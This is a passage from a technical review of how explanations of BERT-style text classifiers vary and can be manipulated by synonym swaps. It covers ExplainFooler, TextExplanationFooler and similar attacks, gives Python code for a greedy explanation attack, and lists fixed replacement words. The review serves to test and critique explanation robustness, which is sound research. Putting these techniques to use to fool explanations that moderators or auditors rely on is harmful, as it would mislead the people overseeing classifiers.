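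The 2024 paper also reports the perturbation ratio of the successful attacks, which is the share of words they replaced. At a Jaccard threshold of 0.50, the ratio was 22% for tweets and 17% for symptom descriptions. To lower the index to 0.50 by replacement alone, an attacker has to replace a third of the words listed in the explanation. Either the replaced words made up a larger share of the explanation than of the text, or unchanged words moved into or out of the list. Burger and colleagues suspect that such movement was at least part of the reason, and warn that LIME's natural variation can be large enough to affect the index.

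### Giving credit for synonyms

When "puked" replaces "vomit" and takes a similar place in the explanation, a patient or doctor would hardly call the explanation different. The Jaccard index treats it as one word lost and another gained. The 2025 paper by Burger and colleagues therefore gives partial credit for synonyms. It pairs each replaced word with its replacement and measures their synonymity on a scale from 0 to 1, using the cosine similarity of their GloVe vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from how words occur together in tweets. The adjusted Jaccard index is

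$$J_W(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{i} \text{Syn}\big(A[i],\, M(A[i])\big)}{|A \cup B|}$$

*M* gives the counterpart of each word, and an unchanged word has a synonymity of 1. If "ache" replaces "pain" in the five-word list and their synonymity is 0.8, the index rises from 4/6 (0.67) to 4.8/6 (0.80). A perfect synonym would raise it only to 0.83, because the denominator still counts both words.

Burger and colleagues applied the adjusted measures to the attacks that had succeeded under the plain ones. At the 60% threshold the success rates changed as follows:

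| Measure | Tweets, plain | Tweets, adjusted | Symptoms, plain | Symptoms, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kendall" | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Spearman's footrule | 100% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Jaccard index | 100% | 5% | 100% | 18% |
| RBO, *p* = 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, *p* = 0.7 | 40% | 33% | 30% | 26% |
| RBO, *p* = 0.9 | 28% | 0% | 28% | 10% |

Most of the "successes" under Jaccard and the footrule thus depended on treating a synonym as a new word. But the adjusted rates probably understate what an attacker could do, because XAIFooler searched for edits that lowered the plain measures, and an attacker who knew about the adjustment would target the adjusted ones.

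The adjusted footrule is also too lenient as printed. It divides a replaced word's rank change by the synonymity, so a rank change of zero stays zero, and an unrelated word that takes over the same rank counts as no change. This may explain part of the drop from 100% to 0%. Word vectors are also a weak test of synonymity, since Burger and colleagues expect even "good" and "frog" to have a similarity above zero.

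For one-for-one replacements, a simpler solution is to compare positions in the text instead of words. The third word of the edited text then corresponds to the third word of the original, even if the words differ. Whether the replacement preserves the meaning is a separate question.

### LIME's variation without an attack

*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, lists small changes to the input, random sampling, repeated runs and the underlying model as sources of instability. Someone who sees only the final explanation cannot tell which source caused the instability. Measuring how much explanations vary without an attack therefore requires varying one source at a time and holding the others fixed.

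The 2023 study by Burger and colleagues kept the texts and the classifiers fixed and changed LIME's sample count. They explained BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT classifiers with counts from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared the results with an explanation at the default of 5,000:

| Texts | Average length | Mean similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 11 tokens | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Symptom descriptions | 29 tokens | 84.0% | 72.9% |
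| Film reviews | 230 tokens | 71.5% | 67.3% |

On film reviews, similarity fell by more than a quarter even though the text and the model were unchanged. The 2024 paper therefore warns that a success threshold near 70% begins to approach the variation LIME shows without an attack on some datasets.

These averages reflect both the randomness of each run and the lower accuracy of runs with few samples. An engineer who always uses 5,000 samples might see less variation. On film reviews, small changes in the sample count made a large difference below 4,000 samples, and adding more helped less after that. The numbers also come from ELI5's TextExplainer, not the original LIME library.

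The same study includes a no-attack baseline for its experiments, measured at somewhat lower sample counts. Each cell gives the range over the three classifiers:

| Texts | Top words compared | Shared without an attack | Shared after random word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 2 | 87–93% | 72–79% |
| Symptom descriptions | 3 | 76–88% | 77–85% |
| Film reviews | 5 | 82–83% | 78–84% |

On tweets, random replacements clearly changed the top words more than a rerun did. On symptom descriptions and film reviews, the ranges for the two overlap, so an attack that left 80% of a review's top five words in place would be hard to tell from chance variation. The order of the top words varied more than which words made the top five. Without an attack, the Spearman correlation of the top five words in film reviews averaged only 0.48 to 0.66, with negative values counted as zero.

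Longer documents need even more samples. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) describes a convolutional network, an older design than BERT, that classifies pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens. With 5,000 samples, LIME's explanations of the same report changed from run to run. About 50,000 samples were close to the minimum for repeatable results, which raised the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes. BERT may need fewer because its input is limited to 512 tokens, but LIME's default of 5,000 does not guarantee a stable explanation.

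### Sampling error in SHAP

KernelSHAP has the same problem, and it can be worse. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) explained the predictions of fine-tuned BERT classifiers on 500 Yelp reviews and 500 texts from MNLI, using five random seeds. In MNLI, a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. They calculated the scores with Captum.

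| Method and sample count | Spearman, Yelp | Shared top 5, Yelp | Spearman, MNLI | Shared top 5, MNLI | Seconds per Yelp review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 2 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 3 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 33 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 123 |
| Shapley value sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 184 |

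With 200 samples, two runs on the same Yelp review shared on average about one of their five most important tokens. With 8,000 samples, more than one of the five still differed. Shapley value sampling adds the words back in random orders, like the six orders worked out for "not very good", and averages how much each word changes the classifier's output. It ranked the tokens of Yelp reviews more consistently, but it is slow because each order requires running the classifier once for every token.

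The correlation fell as texts became longer, and it was already much lower at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that particular words or phrases can strongly affect the label, and that a random sample of a longer text's subsets is less likely to include the combinations that reveal this effect. They also found that the mean squared difference between two runs' scores is a poor test of stability. KernelSHAP with 25 samples had a mean squared difference of 0.00 on Yelp but a rank correlation of 0.04, because scores that are all close to zero differ little even when their order changes.

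None of this applies directly to the Partition explainer, which does not sample at random. A comparison between an original text and an edited one should still use the same `max_evals` for both.

### Variation across retrained models

Gradient methods give the same result every time they are run on one model, but the result can differ between separately trained copies of that model. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers on four datasets, using BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both. The classifiers in a pair differed only in the random starting values of the layers on top of the pre-trained network, and they agreed on 88 to 98% of their predictions. The researchers took the texts to which both classifiers gave the same label and compared the explanations using the Jaccard index of the top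 25% of tokens.

They also compared each trained classifier with an untrained one, which had the same pre-trained network and random values in the layers on top. The averages over all 16 combinations of model and dataset were:

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad (saliency averaged over noisy inputs) | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
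| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

A Jaccard index of 0.56 means that the two explanations share about 72% of their top tokens. Random choices would give an index of about 0.14, so the explanations are related, but the lists still differ noticeably between the two classifiers. For one film review that both classifiers rated positive, the top saliency tokens included "substance", "coloring" and "movie" for one classifier, and "heart" and "suspense" for the other. Only "at" and "yarn" appeared in both lists.

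For the gradient methods, explanations of a trained classifier overlapped about as much with those of a classifier not trained on the task as with those of a second trained one. Much of what these methods highlighted must therefore come from the pre-trained network or the text itself. Zafar and colleagues scored each token by the length of its gradient vector, which removes the sign, so the result may not apply to signed integrated gradients. KernelSHAP's explanations did differ more between trained and untrained classifiers than between trained ones. But KernelSHAP used slightly more than 2,048 samples per text, and at 2,000 Yang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.37 between runs on one Yelp model, so some of the difference between trained classifiers is probably sampling error.

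*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) avoids this confusion. It fine-tunes 200 copies of RoBERTa, or of the French model CamemBERT, that differ only in the random seed. It keeps the copies with equivalent accuracy and the texts that they all classify the same way. Its explainer, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output back through the network by fixed rules, so any difference between two explanations of the same text must come from training.

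Two retrained models may use different words to reach the same label, so their explanations can differ and both be faithful. Variation between retrained models is the right baseline when a supplier delivers a new version of a classifier and the explanations have changed, since retraining without manipulation might have changed them as much. An attack by a text's author needs a different baseline, because the model stays fixed.

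### Disagreement between methods

A person who can choose the explainer has a wider range of explanations to pick from. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared LIME, KernelSHAP and several gradient methods. On text, two methods gave the same rank to less than 10% of their top-*k* words in most cases. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was 0.2 to 0.4. Sampling error may explain some of KernelSHAP's lower agreement.

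*Order in the Court* (2021) found low agreement among LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two SHAP variants. Agreement was lowest on a Transformer, the type of network BERT is. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) found that attention agrees no better with the other methods. The moderate correlations in that study were between methods that share part of their calculation, such as integrated gradients and a SHAP variant built on it.

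Studies differ on which methods agree most. *The Disagreement Problem* found the highest agreement among gradient methods. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023), LIME and SHAP's Partition explainer agreed most, and pairs that included integrated gradients or gradient × input agreed least. Agreement between the less similar methods rose with *k*, partly because longer lists from the same text share more words by chance.

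Two methods that agree may share the same error, so agreement is not evidence of faithfulness. *Order in the Court* accepts rank correlation as an objective test only when the true ranking is available. Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the methods answer different questions. They cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet even a small set of reasonable requirements at once. A test of manipulation must therefore use the same method and settings for the original and the edited text.

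### Testing an edit against the ordinary variation

The following procedure separates the effect of an edit from the noise of the explainer:

1. Before looking at any edited text, fix the explainer and its settings, the similarity measure, its *k* or *p*, and the success threshold.
2. Check that the measure returns 1 for two identical lists.
3. Explain the original text *R* times with different seeds and calculate the similarity of every pair of runs.
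4. Explain the edited text *R* times with new seeds and compare each run with each run on the original.
5. Count the edit as a success only if the similarity is below both the threshold and the range found in step 3.

The average for step 3 has a simple formula, which *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses with Spearman correlation for LIME explanations of document images:

$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{1 \le a < b \le R} \text{sim}\big(\xi^{(a)}, \xi^{(b)}\big)$$

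Here ξ⁽ᵃ⁾ is the explanation from run *a*, and ten runs give 45 pairs. If the consistency is already close to the success threshold, the explainer needs more samples before the test is informative.

This code continues the LIME example and uses extrapolated RBO. `new_text` is the edited text, with words replaced one for one:

```python
import numpy as np
from itertools import combinations

def rbo(a, b, p=0.9):
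    n = min(len(a), len(b))
    overlap = [len(set(a[:d]) & set(b[:d])) / d for d in range(1, n + 1)]
    head = (1 - p) * sum(p ** i * x for i, x in enumerate(overlap))
    return head + p ** n * overlap[-1]

def ranking(t, seed):
    ex = LimeTextExplainer(bow=False, mask_string=tokenizer.mask_token,
                           random_state=seed)
    e = ex.explain_instance(t, predict_proba, labels=(label,),
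                            num_features=10, num_samples=5000)
    return [position for position, score in e.as_map()[label]]

assert predict_proba([new_text])[0].argmax() == label
before = [ranking(text, s) for s in range(10)]
after = [ranking(new_text, s) for s in range(10, 20)]
usual = [rbo(a, b) for a, b in combinations(before, 2)]
edited = [rbo(a, b) for a in before for b in after]
print(np.mean(usual), np.percentile(usual, 5), np.median(edited))
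```

The function `ranking` returns word positions rather than words, so a synonym does not count as a new item. If the median similarity after the edit is below the fifth percentile of the similarities without it, the edit has probably changed the explanation. The 20 explanations take 100,000 runs of the classifier, which is practical for a few disputed texts but not for a large test set.

The new seeds in step 4 matter most when an attack has searched through many candidate edits. Suppose that none of 100 candidates has any real effect, and that noise alone pushes each one below the fifth percentile 5% of the time. There is then about a 99% chance that at least one looks like a success, and the search will select it. Explaining the selected text again with new seeds removes the advantage it gained from noise.

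Step 3 would show no variation for integrated gradients and the Partition explainer, so a better baseline for them is a set of random synonym swaps with the same perturbation ratio as the attack. This control is also useful for LIME, because it shows whether the attacker's chosen words change the explanation more than random swaps do.

According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, the mean similarity is the most natural summary of results over many texts. But a mean of 0.80 could come from small changes in every explanation or from a complete change in one out of five. These are very different risks for a moderator or an auditor who relies on individual explanations, so the results should also include the share of texts whose explanations change more than they ordinarily do without an attack.

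## Swapping words to change gradient and attention explanations

Integrated gradients gives the same scores every time it runs on the same model and text, so a change in its scores after an edit cannot come from sampling noise. In 2021 and 2022, several research groups published attacks that search for the near-synonyms that change the scores most. The idea came from research on images, where gradient explanations had proved easy to change.

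### Why gradients can change when the prediction does not

Two points can have the same output but different gradients. Suppose a network returns the larger of two inputs, *a* and *b*. At *a* = 1.01 and *b* = 1.00, the output is 1.01, and the gradient is 1 for *a* and 0 for *b*. If the inputs swap values, the output is still 1.01, but the gradient is 0 for *a* and 1 for *b*. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also attributes the entire score of 1.01 to *a* before the swap and to *b* after it, because the larger input is larger along the whole path from the baseline.

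Many image networks consist of ReLU units, which return zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The output of such a network is made of flat pieces joined at creases, like the crease at *a* = *b*. The gradient is constant within a piece and jumps at a crease. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) argue that deep networks have so many creases that a tiny edit can push an input across one. They attribute the fragility to the network, since the explanation method correctly measures the slope before and after the edit.

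For smooth networks, the change in the gradient after a small edit δ is approximately

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

where *S* is the class score and *H* is the matrix of its second derivatives, which measure curvature. In a linear model *H* is zero, so the gradient never changes. Ghorbani and colleagues then take the simplest non-linear model, *S* = *g*(*w*·*x*), which adds up weighted inputs and bends the result. The relative change in each input's score is

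$$\frac{(w\cdot\delta)\; g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}$$

If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, *w*·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For *d* equal weights and a weight vector of length 1, this sum is √*d*, so tiny edits to many inputs add up to a large effect. Twenty BERT tokens have 15,360 embedding numbers, for which √*d* is about 124. But the fraction above is the same for every input, so in this simple model all the scores grow or shrink together and their ranking stays the same. The ranking can change only if the network combines several such units with different weights.

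Another limitation of this simple model is that the edit that changes the explanation most also changes the prediction most. In deeper networks, the two edits can point in different directions. Ghorbani and colleagues compared these directions on 1,000 small images and report that they can be perpendicular, which would let an attacker change the explanation while barely changing the prediction.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, turn this into a bound. They consider the surface formed by all inputs with the same output. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface, so it turns quickly wherever the surface bends sharply. For two inputs *p* and *p₀* on the surface,

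$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0)\rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here *n* is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ_max is the strongest curvature nearby, and *d_g* is the length of the shortest route between the inputs along the surface. If the surface is a circle, a step of 0.1 along it turns the gradient by about half a degree when the radius is 10 and by 57 degrees when the radius is 0.1. The route along a folded surface can also be much longer than the straight line between two inputs, so very similar inputs can have very different explanations.

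Dombrowski and colleagues used this weakness to choose the new explanation in advance. They changed a picture of a dog almost invisibly so that its explanation resembled that of a cat. They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each, and the predicted class never changed. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked 512 images and also tested random noise as a control. At the largest noise level, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000 under random noise alone. Targeted edits changed the explanations far more, but the control shows that they were unstable even without an attacker.

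The bound applies to the plain gradient in networks with a smooth version of ReLU. It does not cover BERT, which has attention layers and a different smooth activation function. Swapping a word also changes the input much more than faintly altering pixels does, because it replaces a token's whole embedding. A text explanation might therefore change a lot even if the surface is only moderately curved.

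### Why text needs a different search

An image attack can follow a gradient of its own. Dombrowski and colleagues minimise

$$\lVert h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\rVert^2$$

where *h* is the explanation, *hᵗ* the explanation the attacker would like, *g* the network's output and γ the weight on keeping that output unchanged. They adjust the pixels step by step until this sum is small. The same procedure on a text would adjust the embeddings, and as Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, an adjusted embedding may not correspond to any word.

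An attacker on text therefore has to choose from a finite list of edited versions. *S-GBT* (2026), which proposes a way to guarantee that predictions survive synonym swaps, writes this list as

$$S_{\text{adv}}(x) = \{\langle w_1', \dots, w_N'\rangle \mid w_i' \in \mathcal{S}(w_i) \cup \{w_i\}\}$$

where *𝒮*(*wᵢ*) is the set of synonyms of word *i*. With 15 synonyms per word, a 20-word sentence has 16²⁰ versions, or about 10²⁴. Attackers cannot try them all, so they change one word at a time and keep the best result so far.

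### The word-swap search

Attacks on predictions already worked this way. *destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on Bangla classifiers, names TextFooler as a standard baseline for ranking words by importance and then replacing them with synonyms. Researchers adapted this search to explanations mainly by changing what it tries to maximise:

1. Explain the original text and record its label.
2. Hide each word in turn, and rank the words by how much the prediction or the explanation changes.
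3. Take the highest-ranked word that is not a stop word, such as "the" or "of", and list possible replacements. The usual source is a set of counter-fitted word vectors, which researchers have adjusted to keep antonyms from being close neighbours.
4. Remove candidates with a different part of speech. Some attacks also remove those that make the sentence too dissimilar from the original.
5. Insert each remaining candidate, discard any that changes the label, and explain the rest.
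6. Keep the candidate whose explanation differs most from the original one.
7. Move to the next word, until the share of replaced words reaches a limit.

This code runs the search against integrated gradients. It continues the earlier examples, and the user supplies `candidates(words, i)`, a function that returns the filtered replacements for word *i*:

```python
def explain(words):
    enc = tokenizer(words, is_split_into_words=True,
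                    truncation=True, return_tensors="pt")
    ids, owner = enc["input_ids"], enc.word_ids()
    special = torch.tensor([w is None for w in owner])
    base = ids.masked_fill(~special, tokenizer.pad_token_id)
    attr = lig.attribute(ids, baselines=base,
                         additional_forward_args=(enc["attention_mask"],))
    scores = np.zeros(len(words))
    for w, s in zip(owner, attr.sum(dim=-1)[0].tolist()):
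        if w is not None:
            scores[w] += s
    return scores

def distance(a, b):
    return (1 - np.corrcoef(a, b)[0, 1]) / 2

def swap(words, i, new):
    return words[:i] + [new] + words[i + 1:]

def attack(words, candidates, max_ratio=0.1):
    start = explain(words)
    effect = [distance(explain(swap(words, i, tokenizer.mask_token)), start)
              for i in range(len(words))]
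    current, best, changed = list(words), 0.0, 0
    for i in np.argsort(effect)[::-1]:
        if (changed + 1) / len(words) > max_ratio:
            break
        texts = [swap(current, i, c) for c in candidates(words, i)]
        texts = [t for t in texts
                 if predict_proba([" ".join(t)])[0].argmax() == label]
        scored = [(distance(explain(t), start), t) for t in texts]
        if scored and max(scored)[0] > best:
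            best, current = max(scored)
            changed += 1
    return current, best
```

For a 20-word sentence with 15 candidates per word and two replacements, the search needs at most 51 explanations if every word it tries yields a usable swap. At 50 steps each, that is 2,550 forward and backward passes. The random-swap control from the previous section should draw its replacements from the same candidate lists and also keep the label.

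The search is greedy, so it misses pairs of swaps that work only in combination. Its result is therefore a lower bound on how much the explanation can change.

Three attacks on gradient or attention explanations follow this pattern. Sinha, Chen and colleagues introduced ExplainFooler in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021). Ivankay and colleagues introduced TextExplanationFooler and TransformerExplanationAttack in the two papers that define attribution robustness in the opening section. XAIFooler, covered in the next section, applies a similar search to LIME.

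| | ExplainFooler | TextExplanationFooler | TransformerExplanationAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks words by their effect on | Prediction | Explanation | Explanation |
| Source of candidates | 50 nearest word vectors | 15 nearest word vectors | 15 suggestions from a language model |
| Filters | Stop words, part of speech, word distance, sentence similarity | Stop words, part of speech | Stop words |
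| Maximises | Distance between the scores, or shift in their centre | Drop in Pearson correlation | Drop in Pearson correlation |
| Most words replaced | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Explanations attacked | Integrated gradients, LIME | Saliency, integrated gradients, attention | Saliency, integrated gradients, attention |

### ExplainFooler

Sinha and colleagues ran ExplainFooler on 500 sentences from SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts, and on 500 news items from AG News. They also used long film reviews from IMDB. They ran integrated gradients with 50 steps and a baseline of padding tokens. When the tokenizer split a word, they gave the word the fragment score with the largest absolute value.

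They tried two objectives, the ordinary (L2) distance between the two lists of scores and the shift in their centre of mass. The centre of mass is a poor target as they define it, because the formula uses signed scores and can put the centre outside the sentence. For example, two words at positions 0 and 1 with scores of +0.5 and −0.4 have a centre at −4. The L2 attack generally did better on SST-2, and its results for DistilBERT are below. Each number is the average Spearman correlation between the original explanation and the new one, so lower values mean a larger change.

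| Words replaced | Integrated gradients, attack | Integrated gradients, random swaps | LIME, attack | LIME, random swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 10–20% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 20–30% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 30–40% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

The paper's abstract reports that rank correlation drops by over 20% when the attack changes fewer than 10% of the words. Random swaps alone lower it by about 20%. The search adds 0.15 to the drop for both explainers, less than half of the total change.

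On longer texts the search adds less. These are the results for integrated gradients with under 10% of words replaced, with the random control in brackets:

| Texts | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.65 (0.80) | 0.64 (0.81) | 0.53 (0.73) |
| AG News | 0.81 (0.86) | 0.73 (0.82) | 0.38 (0.63) |
| IMDB | 0.69 (0.71) | 0.75 (0.80) | 0.45 (0.55) |

For DistilBERT, the gap between attack and control is 0.15 on SST-2, 0.05 on news and 0.02 on long reviews, and the last of these could easily be due to chance.

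Sinha and colleagues trained the BERT in the right-hand column on texts that TextFooler had altered to change its predictions. Such adversarial training is supposed to make a model more robust, but this model's explanations were less stable than those of the other two, even under random swaps. The researchers did not test an ordinary BERT, so the training may have made the explanations less stable, or BERT may simply differ from DistilBERT and RoBERTa.

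The paper also reports the share of words that stay in the top half of the list. On SST-2 with DistilBERT and integrated gradients, this share was 0.77 after the attack and 0.81 after random swaps, and the gap never exceeded 0.04 at any level of replacement. For two unrelated lists, the share would be about 0.5. By this measure, the attack mostly reordered words within each half.

The LIME results need more caution. Sinha and colleagues used only 500 samples per explanation, a tenth of LIME's default, and did not report how much LIME varied on unedited text. Sampling noise lowers the correlations in both LIME columns. It can also widen the gap between them, because the attack chooses among up to 50 candidates per word and can pick ones whose explanations changed by chance. The paper does not describe rerunning LIME on the selected texts, which would help correct for this. On AG News with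 RoBERTa, random swaps sometimes changed LIME's explanations more than the attack did. With 30–40% of words replaced, the correlation was 0.36 for random swaps and 0.51 for the attack.

The LIME results for SST-2 also contain a printing error. The tables of rank correlations and top-half overlaps have the same 45 numbers. The numbers are probably correlations, because values as low as 0.23 would be far below the overlap of 0.5 expected from two random lists.

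Sinha and colleagues also replaced negative correlations with zero before averaging. This hides cases where the attack reversed the ranking of the words, so the averages understate the change. Unrelated rankings of ten words would then have an average correlation of about 0.13 instead of zero.

The label stayed the same in every reported result, but the classifier's confidence sometimes fell. DistilBERT gave "a sometimes tedious film" a 0.98 probability of being negative, but gave "a occasionally exasperating flick" only 0.57. Its average confidence on SST-2 fell from 0.97 to 0.82 after four swaps. When a classifier becomes this much less certain, its explanation should change too. But falling confidence cannot fully explain the changes, because RoBERTa's average confidence stayed at 0.98 throughout and its explanations changed about as much when the attack replaced few words.

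Readers would notice that many of the sentences had been edited. "It's slow very, very slow" became "it's slow crucially, highly lent", apparently because "lent" is French for "slow". On SST-2, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from 131 to about 287 for DistilBERT's edited sentences.

### TextExplanationFooler

Ivankay and colleagues tested TextExplanationFooler more broadly, on five datasets with texts ranging from short film-review sentences to news articles that average 919 words. They trained three transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) and three older architectures. They explained all six with saliency and integrated gradients, and also used attention for the four that have attention layers.

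The attack lowered the correlation more than random swaps did for every dataset, model and explainer. Ivankay and colleagues present most of these results as curves, without a table of values. For saliency and integrated gradients, they found no architecture clearly more robust than the others. Attention seemed more stable in transformers than in the older networks.

They also replaced parts of the search with random choices to see which parts mattered. The attack was only slightly weaker when it took the words in random order but still used the best synonym for each. When it kept the original order but picked synonyms at random, it was only slightly better than fully random swaps. Most of the effect therefore comes from trying many synonyms and keeping the best one. A tester short of computing time could skip the ranking in step 2 of the search with little loss in attack strength, at least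 when the attack may change a fair share of the words.

The algorithm's stopping rule also needs correcting in any reimplementation. For a text of |*s*| words with *r* replacements, both papers by Ivankay and colleagues give the test as *r*/|*s*| + 1 > ρ_max, which is always true because ρ_max is at most 0.4. The left side was presumably meant to be (*r* + 1)/|*s*|, which the code above uses.

#### Attention, layer by layer

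Averaging BERT's 144 attention heads could hide changes in single heads, so Ivankay and colleagues attacked each head separately, replacing up to 20% of the words. Attention weights changed more in later layers than in earlier ones, and heads in the same layer were about equally stable. The researchers do not explain the difference between layers, but one plausible cause is that a swap at first changes only the replaced token's vector, and each layer then spreads the change to other tokens.

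Importance is commonly read from the last layer, as in the attention code in an earlier section. This evidence suggests that last-layer explanations are among the easiest to change by editing the text. Explanations from earlier layers are more stable, but that doesn't mean they explain the prediction better.

#### Attacks without access to the model

Ivankay and colleagues tested whether edits prepared on one model and explainer also work on another. The transferred edits changed explanations more than random swaps did. In the best cases, with about 10% of the words replaced, they lowered the average correlation by roughly 0.4 more than random swaps. They were still much weaker than a direct attack.

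Ivankay and colleagues also built a version that needs no queries when the author edits the text. They split each test set in half, attacked every text in one half on all their models and explainers, and counted the replacements. The result is a fixed list for each dataset, with the most frequent replacements first:

| News | Film reviews (IMDB) | Film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|
| reuters → goldman | movie → cinematographic | movie → cinematographic |
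| said → avowed | film → cine | film → cinematographic |
| new → nouvelle | good → decent | story → conte |
| oil → tar | bad → wicked | comedy → humorist |

To attack a new text, the author works down the list and replaces each word that appears in the text, up to the limit. On the held-out half, this lowered the correlation more than random swaps did. The method cannot check whether the label has changed, because it never runs the classifier. The list came from the same datasets and kinds of model as the test, so the swaps might affect a platform's own classifier less.

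Swaps from these lists would be easy to recognise. A post with "cinematographic" in place of every "movie" would look odd to a moderator, and a platform could search for the replacements automatically.

### Swaps that change the meaning

Changed scores are evidence of a fragile explanation only if the edited text keeps its meaning. One of Ivankay and colleagues' main examples does not meet this condition. The original news item reports that Romanians are pitching a site for an American military base to Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary. The attack replaces "rumsfeld" with "clinton", "location" with "places" and "romania" with "rumania". The classifier still assigns the item to world news, with a probability of 0.97 instead of 0.99, and the correlation between the explanations for the two versions falls to −0.07.

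"Rumania" is a true synonym, but "clinton" names a different person. A classifier may have learned different associations for the two names, and a faithful explanation should then give them different scores. The same applies to replacing "reuters" with "goldman", since this swaps a news agency for what most readers would take for a bank.

The filters allow these swaps partly because politicians' names occur in similar sentences and so have similar word vectors. Both names are also proper nouns, so the part-of-speech filter accepts them. TextExplanationFooler measures sentence similarity after the attack but does not use it to reject candidates.

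Word vectors also mix up different senses of a word. In an example from the later paper by Ivankay and colleagues, TextExplanationFooler replaced "press" with "newspaper" in "press the delete key". Atmakuri and colleagues had a similar problem when they used the dictionary WordNet, where "last year's taxes" became "endure year's taxes".

The published results do not show how many successful attacks depend on such swaps. A tester can find out by having someone read the edited texts without seeing the explanations, then calculating the success rate only on the texts that kept their meaning. Excluding names from the candidates before the search would remove one of the most common problems.

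### TransformerExplanationAttack

TransformerExplanationAttack, from December 2022, finds replacements that fit the sentence by masking a word and taking the 15 most likely words for its place from DistilBERT's language model. It produced the opening section's swap of "hit" for "press", which is fluent and correct.

Ivankay and colleagues score the result with the ratio that the opening section described, the change in the explanation divided by the change in the text:

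$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde{s}\in N(s)} \frac{d\big[A(\tilde{s},F),\,A(s,F)\big]}{d_s(\tilde{s},s)}, \qquad d = \frac{1-r}{2}$$

Here *r* is the Pearson correlation of the two attributions, and *d_s* is the distance between the texts. They modelled *k* on the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope of a function between any two points. They measured *d_s* with two sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and with the relative increase in perplexity.

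The two edits of "press the delete key" show what drives *k*. The text distances in this table follow from the published values of *r* and *k*:

| Replacement for "press" | *r* | Change in explanation, *d* | Change in text, *d_s* | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hit | −0.05 | 0.525 | 0.018 | 30 |
| newspaper | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 1.1 |

"Hit" changes the explanation 2.6 times as much as "newspaper" does, but its *k* is 27 times as high. Most of the difference comes from the denominator. When the encoder rates two texts as nearly identical, a small error in their similarity changes *k* a lot. For example, a similarity of 0.99 instead of 0.98 doubles it. Anyone who reports *k* should therefore also report its numerator and denominator.

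The paper compares the new attack with TextExplanationFooler on 16 combinations of model and explainer for each of the five datasets. It adds up *k* over the whole range of replacement shares. For most combinations, this total was 30–50% higher for the new attack when a sentence encoder measured the text distance, and 50–150% higher when perplexity did. The new attack also produced lower correlations between explanations, so gentler edits do not explain all of the gain. The perplexity result is less impressive than it looks because the attack takes its words from one language model, and perplexity measures their fluency using a related kind of model.

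The published algorithm keeps whichever candidate changes the explanation most, regardless of how much the text changes, rather than searching for the highest *k*. A direct search for *k* might find higher values, so the reported ones are lower bounds here too.

Asking a language model for candidates takes time. With a full-size BERT, an attack on one text took roughly twice as long as with TextExplanationFooler. Using DistilBERT cut the time by 25–35%, and masking several words at once brought it down to about the same level as TextExplanationFooler. In a 100-word text with a limit of 15 replacements, masking five words at a time reduces the number of language-model queries from 15 to 3. However, the model then has less context for predicting each word, because other important words are also hidden.

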